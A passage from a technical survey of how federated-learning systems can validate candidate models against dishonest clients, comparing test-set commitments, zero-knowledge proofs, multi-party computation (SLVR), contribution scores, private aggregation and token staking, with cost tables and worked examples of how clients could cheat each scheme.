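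In client-side validation, the client should commit to its test set before the candidate models exist, so that it can't target its relabelling at the examples on which A and B disagree. Committing just before the computation is too late, because the client has already received the candidates and can find those examples.

Making clients commit to their test sets early doesn't stop every attack. An attacker can still plant trigger examples in the test set from the beginning. A client can also block updates it has never seen. After receiving the current model but before the next update, it can commit to a test set labeled entirely with the current model's answers. The current model then scores 100%, and an update that changes 6% of those answers scores 94%, no matter how much better it is.

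Committing to the test set before training begins would prevent this, but the test set would then become outdated. If clients can add new patients later, each addition gives them another chance to tamper. A commitment also can't show which patients the client left out.

### Proving an accuracy

With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can convince the server that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For an accuracy report, the statement could be:

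"I have n examples that match this commitment, and the model with this fingerprint gives the labelled answer for c of them."

The client translates the test into a long list of equations, called a circuit, and produces a proof that it knows data satisfying all of them. The server can check the proof without repeating the test, and it learns only c and n about the examples. A client that knows no such data has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

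*ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a closely matching design for banking. A bank commits to a lending model and a validation set, then proves to a regulator that measures such as fairness gaps stay within agreed limits. The bank can prove some measures from committed summary counts, which takes little computation. Others require running the model on every record, so the bank proves them only for a random sample of the committed data. Accuracy would belong to this second group unless the client also proved how it got its counts. Sampling reduces precision. If a client with 10,000 examples proved an accuracy of 90% on 400 of them, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.3.

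A proof over false labels is still valid. The circuit takes the labels as inputs and checks only whether the model's answers match them. If a hospital labels a scan with a tumour as healthy and the model also answers "healthy", the proof counts that as a match. Copies of a record count as separate examples unless the circuit checks for duplicates, and even then slightly altered copies would pass the check.

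False labels are less of a problem when the model is secret and the test set is public. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), clients commit to their own models and prove the models' accuracy on a public dataset. Anyone can inspect the labels, but the federation needs suitable public data.

*ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) applies proofs directly to federated evaluation. The server publishes a model, a maximum loss and a nonce for the round. Each client with an average loss below the maximum sends a proof, and the server counts the valid proofs. Clients needed 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for a small image network on MNIST and about 0.13 seconds for a network that recognises activities from phone sensors. Each proof was smaller than 1 KiB.

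These times are a poor guide to how long it would take to check a real test. Part of the paper describes a circuit that runs the model, but its list of limitations says that the circuit checks only whether the loss is below the maximum. A dishonest client could enter a loss of zero without testing anything and get a valid proof. Even the full circuit, as described, doesn't tie the proof to a committed test set, so a client could test on its easiest examples.

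### Evidence that data are genuine

A proof can show that data are genuine only if someone trustworthy has vouched for them. *ZKPROV* (2025) does something similar for training data by proving that a language model's answer comes from a model trained on an authorised dataset. The proof took 0.84 seconds for a single dataset with an eight-billion-parameter model.

In a hospital federation, scanners could sign each image when they record it, and the hospital could prove that every test image carries a valid signature. This would exclude invented and edited images. It wouldn't show that the doctor's diagnosis was right or that the hospital had included all its difficult cases. Rizzini and colleagues conclude that verifying data in federated learning looks feasible but that few systems do it.

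An audit could check the labels. If a client had committed to 1,000 examples and changed 60 labels, an auditor who inspected 50 examples at random would see at least one changed label about 96% of the time. The auditor would need enough expertise to recognise a wrong diagnosis and permission to see patients' records, so someone outside the hospital would see some of the data, though the server would still see none.

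### What proofs cost

The latest measurements are mostly for large language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a test of 1,000 examples of that length would take more than nine days per candidate. A faster system in the same comparison, Attestable, handles 53 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model and a newer processor. If it kept up that speed on test examples, the same test would take about 11 hours.

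*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs chosen by an auditor. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the proof for one pass over 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. These times cover only some of the model's operations, and the inputs were artificial numbers, so the experiment measured proof times but not a real model's accuracy.

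Proofs can be large as well as slow. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves how much value each record in a dataset has for a model. The proof took about 80 seconds for 65,536 records, but in a test with 100 classes it grew to 1.76 GB.

Because proving accuracy can take a lot of computation, designers may choose to prove something easier. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), clients prove the cosine similarity between their model and a benchmark model, which measures how closely the two sets of parameters point in the same direction. Cosine similarity is easy to express in a circuit, but a model whose parameters point in roughly the same direction as the benchmark's can still make many mistakes.

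A proof for a few hundred examples may be practical for a hospital with a small image classifier, though none of these measurements covers that case. Enclaves are much faster; CrowdGuard took half a minute for 20 models.

### Letting other computers run the test

The federation can have several other computers do a client's calculation instead of checking the client's work. Secure multi-party computation lets these computers work together on data that none of them can read. It starts with secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts. For example, a client could split 372 into 815, 204 and 353, which add up to 1,372. Dividing that sum by 1,000 leaves a remainder of 372. One or two parts reveal nothing about the original number. The computers can add shared numbers by adding their parts, but they must exchange messages to multiply them.

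Choi and colleagues use this method in SLVR to test each client's update on other clients' data. The computers may be separate servers or clients chosen for the task, and fewer than half of them may be dishonest. A round works as follows:

1. Each client trains the model and sends shares of its update and of some validation examples to the computers.
2. For each update, the computers choose 2m + 1 clients at random, where m is the assumed number of malicious clients. Even if all m are among them, most of the chosen clients are honest.
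3. The computers run the updated model and the previous global model on each chosen client's examples. The score is the change in accuracy.
4. They sort the scores, drop m/2 from each end and average the remaining m + 1.
5. They keep the updates with the best averages, removing as many as there are assumed to be malicious clients. They also remove any update whose size exceeds a set multiple of the median size.
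6. They add up the accepted updates and reveal only the result.

No one sees the individual scores or which updates passed. The computers can calculate other measures, and Choi and colleagues also tried one based on the model's confidence in its answers. Clients submit their examples without seeing the other clients' updates, so they can't search for examples on which those updates do badly. But a malicious client knows its own update, so it could label its examples with its own model's answers.

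To limit the effect of corrupted examples, SLVR relies on most of the chosen clients being honest and on the trimmed mean. With ten malicious clients in 100, the computers choose 21 clients per update and drop the five highest and five lowest scores. About 0.5% of random draws would include six or more malicious clients. If six gave an update the maximum score of 1, one of those scores would remain among the 11 averaged and could raise the average by up to about 0.09.

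In the experiments, the attackers knew how each defence worked and adapted to it. Against SLVR, they could also set their validation scores to the most damaging values. The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds with 10% of clients malicious.

| Dataset | Best of four other defences | SLVR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 43.1% | 83.6% |
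| CIFAR-10 | 29.1% | 73.3% |

The other defences limited the size of updates or compared them with a reference, and three of them used a public set of 10,000 examples. All the defences usually performed about equally well against simpler attacks, such as reversed updates or wrong labels, so SLVR's advantage was largest against attackers who knew the rules. SLVR also performed better when clients switched from MNIST to SVHN during training. Defences that relied on public MNIST data rejected every update from the SVHN clients.

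This protection is expensive. The next table gives the cost of the accuracy check alone, with ten validation examples per client.

| Network and number of clients | Time on a local network | Time over the internet | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 10 clients | 13 s | 110 s | 42 MB |
| LeNet-5, 20 clients | 20 s | 175 s | 70 MB |
| ResNet-18, 10 clients | 262 s | 35 min | 2.0 GB |
| ResNet-18, 20 clients | 429 s | 58 min | 2.2 GB |

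For ResNet-18 with 20 clients, checking the size of the updates took another 14 minutes and 9.6 GB of data with simulated internet delays. Choi and colleagues ran all the parties on one laptop, and more powerful machines could do much of the work in parallel. The benchmarks cover only the case where the three computers follow the protocol but may try to spy on the data. Protecting against computers that break the protocol would take more time and data.

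The accuracy experiments used 100 clients, but the overhead measurements used at most 20. With 10% of clients malicious, the number of predictions on updated models rises from 300 for ten clients to 21,000 for 100. Choosing between two finished candidates takes only 200 predictions if ten validators have ten examples each. However, a measured accuracy of 90% on those 100 examples has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the test could detect a badly damaged model but not a difference of one point.

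### Scoring clients when their updates are hidden

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, but every client knows its own. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate how much each client contributes to a round. Let M₀ be the model before the round, M the model after it and U the client's update. The client can test the models M₀, M, M₀ + U and M − U.

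The simplest score, called leave-one-out, is the accuracy of M minus the accuracy of M − U. The paper's Fair-Private score averages this with the gain from adding U to M₀, then scales the scores so they add up to the accuracy of M. Both scores depend on the client's own report, so a client can raise its score by lying.

The second new score, Everybody-Else, avoids this by using only other clients' reports. Each client j reports how much the rest of the group contributes:

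rⱼ = [v(M) − v(M₀ + Uⱼ)] + [v(M − Uⱼ) − v(M₀)]

where v is a model's accuracy or another measure of quality. Client i's raw score is the sum of all the reports except its own, divided by a constant.

In tests with nine clients on three medical image datasets and CIFAR-10, Everybody-Else ranked clients in an order close to that given by Shapley values, which average a client's contribution over every possible group but require access to individual updates. Its rank correlation with the Shapley ranking was 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out and 0.00 to 0.21 for cosine similarity between the client's model and the global one. This is more reason to doubt that an easily proved similarity score can replace an accuracy test.

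Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a client could lower other clients' scores by reporting a smaller number. They maintain that it can't directly change its own, but the final scaling makes this possible. If R is the sum of all the reports and N the number of clients, the scaled score of client i simplifies to

v(M) · (R − rᵢ) / ((N − 1) · R)

A smaller rᵢ therefore raises the client's own score. In one of the paper's examples, three clients honestly report 6, 4 and 2, and the first contributes nothing. Their scores are 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25. If the first client reports 0 instead, the scores become 1.50, 0.50 and 1.00, and that client ranks first.

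The paper suggests replacing the sum with a median or looking for unusual reports. It also assumes that clients don't collude or create fake identities, and that they all test on the same representative dataset. A federation with such a dataset would already have solved much of the problem with local test sets.

### What reports and candidates reveal

A single accuracy score can reveal information about individual patients when the test set is small. If a model scores 100% on ten examples, anyone who has the model and knows that a certain patient's scan is among the ten can run the model on that scan and learn the recorded diagnosis. Changes between reports can be just as revealing. If a hospital reports 372 correct answers out of 400, adds one patient and then reports 372 out of 401 for the same model, the model must have got the new patient wrong.

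A dishonest server can also design models to extract information about the test data. It could send a model that diagnoses a disease in every patient. If the client reported 2% accuracy on 400 examples, the server would learn that eight of them have the disease. It could also send two models that differ only on inputs very similar to one person's scan, then compare their reported accuracies to infer whether that scan is in the test set.

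Commey and colleagues cite this kind of leakage as a reason to reveal only whether the loss is below a limit. This reveals less per test, but a server can still narrow down the loss by repeating the test with different limits. In CrowdGuard, clients check which program the server's enclave is running before they answer, so that the server can't send fake validation requests.

Candidate models also leak information from one client to another. Suppose G₁ is the plain average of nine clients' models and G₂ also includes a tenth. A validator that receives both can calculate

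10 · G₂ − 9 · G₁

which is exactly the tenth client's model. Anyone with that model can try to reconstruct the data that trained it. FedGreed's candidates have this form, though its server tests them itself. Two successive global models are safer because their difference combines all of a round's updates. But if only two clients contributed, each can subtract its own update and recover the other's. To protect updates, a server that uses client-side validation should avoid sending candidates that differ by only one or two clients.

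### Adding up hidden reports

Since weighted accuracy needs only the totals of correct answers and examples, clients can hide their individual reports from the server. One way is for each pair of clients to agree on a random number, which one of them adds to its report and the other subtracts. In the earlier example of three hospitals, the messages for candidate A could be:

| | Correct answers | Random numbers | Message to the server |
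|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 7,440 | +5,210 +1,870 | 14,520 |
| Hospital 2 | 1,200 | −5,210 +3,300 | −710 |
| Hospital 3 | 390 | −1,870 −3,300 | −4,780 |
| Total | 9,030 | 0 | 9,030 |

Real protocols use much larger random numbers and let the totals wrap around, so a message reveals nothing about the report inside it. The hospitals send their test-set sizes the same way, and these add up to 10,000. The server divides the totals and gets 0.903, the same weighted accuracy it would get from open reports.

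However, the server can no longer calculate a median or trimmed mean, or look for outliers. If Hospital 3 claimed −10,000 correct answers, it would see only a strange total.

A range check prevents the most extreme lies. Each client proves that its hidden numbers satisfy

0 ≤ correct answers ≤ examples ≤ cap

and that they are the same numbers it added to the total. The cap limits the weight of any one client. A client can still report 0 for A and 1 for B, so attackers still need only about 2% of the weight to overturn a two-point lead.

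A stricter check could also limit the difference between a client's two accuracies. A limit of ten points would raise the share of the weight that attackers need to one sixth. But an honest hospital would have to understate the difference or stay out of the vote if one model really were much more accurate on its patients.

*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how much computation such checks require for model updates, which may contain millions of numbers. One system checks only a random sample of them, and another had been tested only on lists of about 16 numbers. The amount of computation matters much less for validation, since a report on two candidates contains just three numbers. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), proving that the size of a small image network's update was within limits took 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters.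 A proof for three numbers should take a tiny fraction of that time.

Secure multi-party computation can provide both privacy and robust averaging because, as in SLVR, the computers can sort the reports and drop the extremes without reading them. This requires the federation to run a more complex computation and find several operators that won't collude.

### Staking tokens on a vote

A federation can also try to make lying unprofitable. In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, clients stake tokens when they train or vote. In each round, some clients propose updates, and the others test the combined model on their own data. A client votes to accept the model if the model's score is at least 95% of the previous round's, and the majority decides. Voters in the minority lose their stakes to those in the majority. If the model is rejected, everyone who contributed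 to it also loses a stake. Clients without enough tokens have to leave permanently.

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, counts the votes and transfers the tokens. *FedBlock* uses one to average verifiers' scores. Anyone can inspect the program and no one can secretly change it, so participants don't have to trust a server to calculate the results. But the program can't check whether a vote or score came from an honest test.

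The experiments used 50 clients, each starting with 64 tokens. In every round, five clients trained and the other 45 voted. The attackers trained on wrong labels. The table shows accuracy for loan defaults and AUROC for chest X-rays. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a patient with a disease above one without it (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Malicious clients | Loans, no defence | Loans, staking | X-rays, no defence | X-rays, staking |
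|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.3% | 96.5% | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 94.6% | 96.9% | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 80.1% | 95.2% | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 70.9% | 95.5% | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Without attackers, the results were 97.5% and 0.695. Staking prevented most of the damage, but in these comparisons the malicious clients always voted honestly. The paper justifies this with a proof that dishonest votes lose money and with a separate simulation in which all updates were honest. In that simulation, malicious voters ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds.

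In the proof, a dishonest voter loses 0.31 of a stake on average. This figure rests on the assumption that the malicious share of voters is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, although elsewhere the paper assumes that malicious clients are a minority. If they are always a minority and honest voters always agree, dishonest votes lose every time, but a malicious majority would be paid for lying under the same rules. The result also depends on attackers caring about tokens, and someone who stands to gain more from a backdoor may accept the loss.

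The rules don't distinguish between a dishonest voter and an honest one with unusual data. In the earlier example of ten honest hospitals, suppose B is the current model and A is the update. A improves accuracy from 90% to 91% at six hospitals but lowers it from 90% to 80% at four with older scanners. The four correctly report that A is worse for their patients, but the other six outvote them. With a stake of eight tokens, each of the four loses eight and each of the six gains about 5.3.

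Over many votes, the voters' gains and losses cancel out. If the losing side is always the same size, a client breaks even only if it loses as often as the average voter. A hospital with unusual patients will probably lose more often and eventually have to leave. With 64 tokens and a stake of eight, it would run out of tokens after eight more losses than its winnings cover. It could stay by voting the way it expects the majority to vote instead of reporting what its own test shows, but the server would then lose the information it wanted from that hospital.

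Honest clients that propose updates face a similar risk. When 40% of clients are malicious, about 93% of random groups of five include at least one attacker. If the voters reject a group's combined model, its honest members lose their stakes too. In the loan experiment, large stakes removed attackers faster but could also shorten honest clients' time in the system.

The X-ray experiment used non-IID data, but the researchers kept only the ten most common diseases so that every client could have examples of each. They reported average token balances for honest and malicious clients, which don't show whether the honest clients with the most unusual data were the ones losing tokens.
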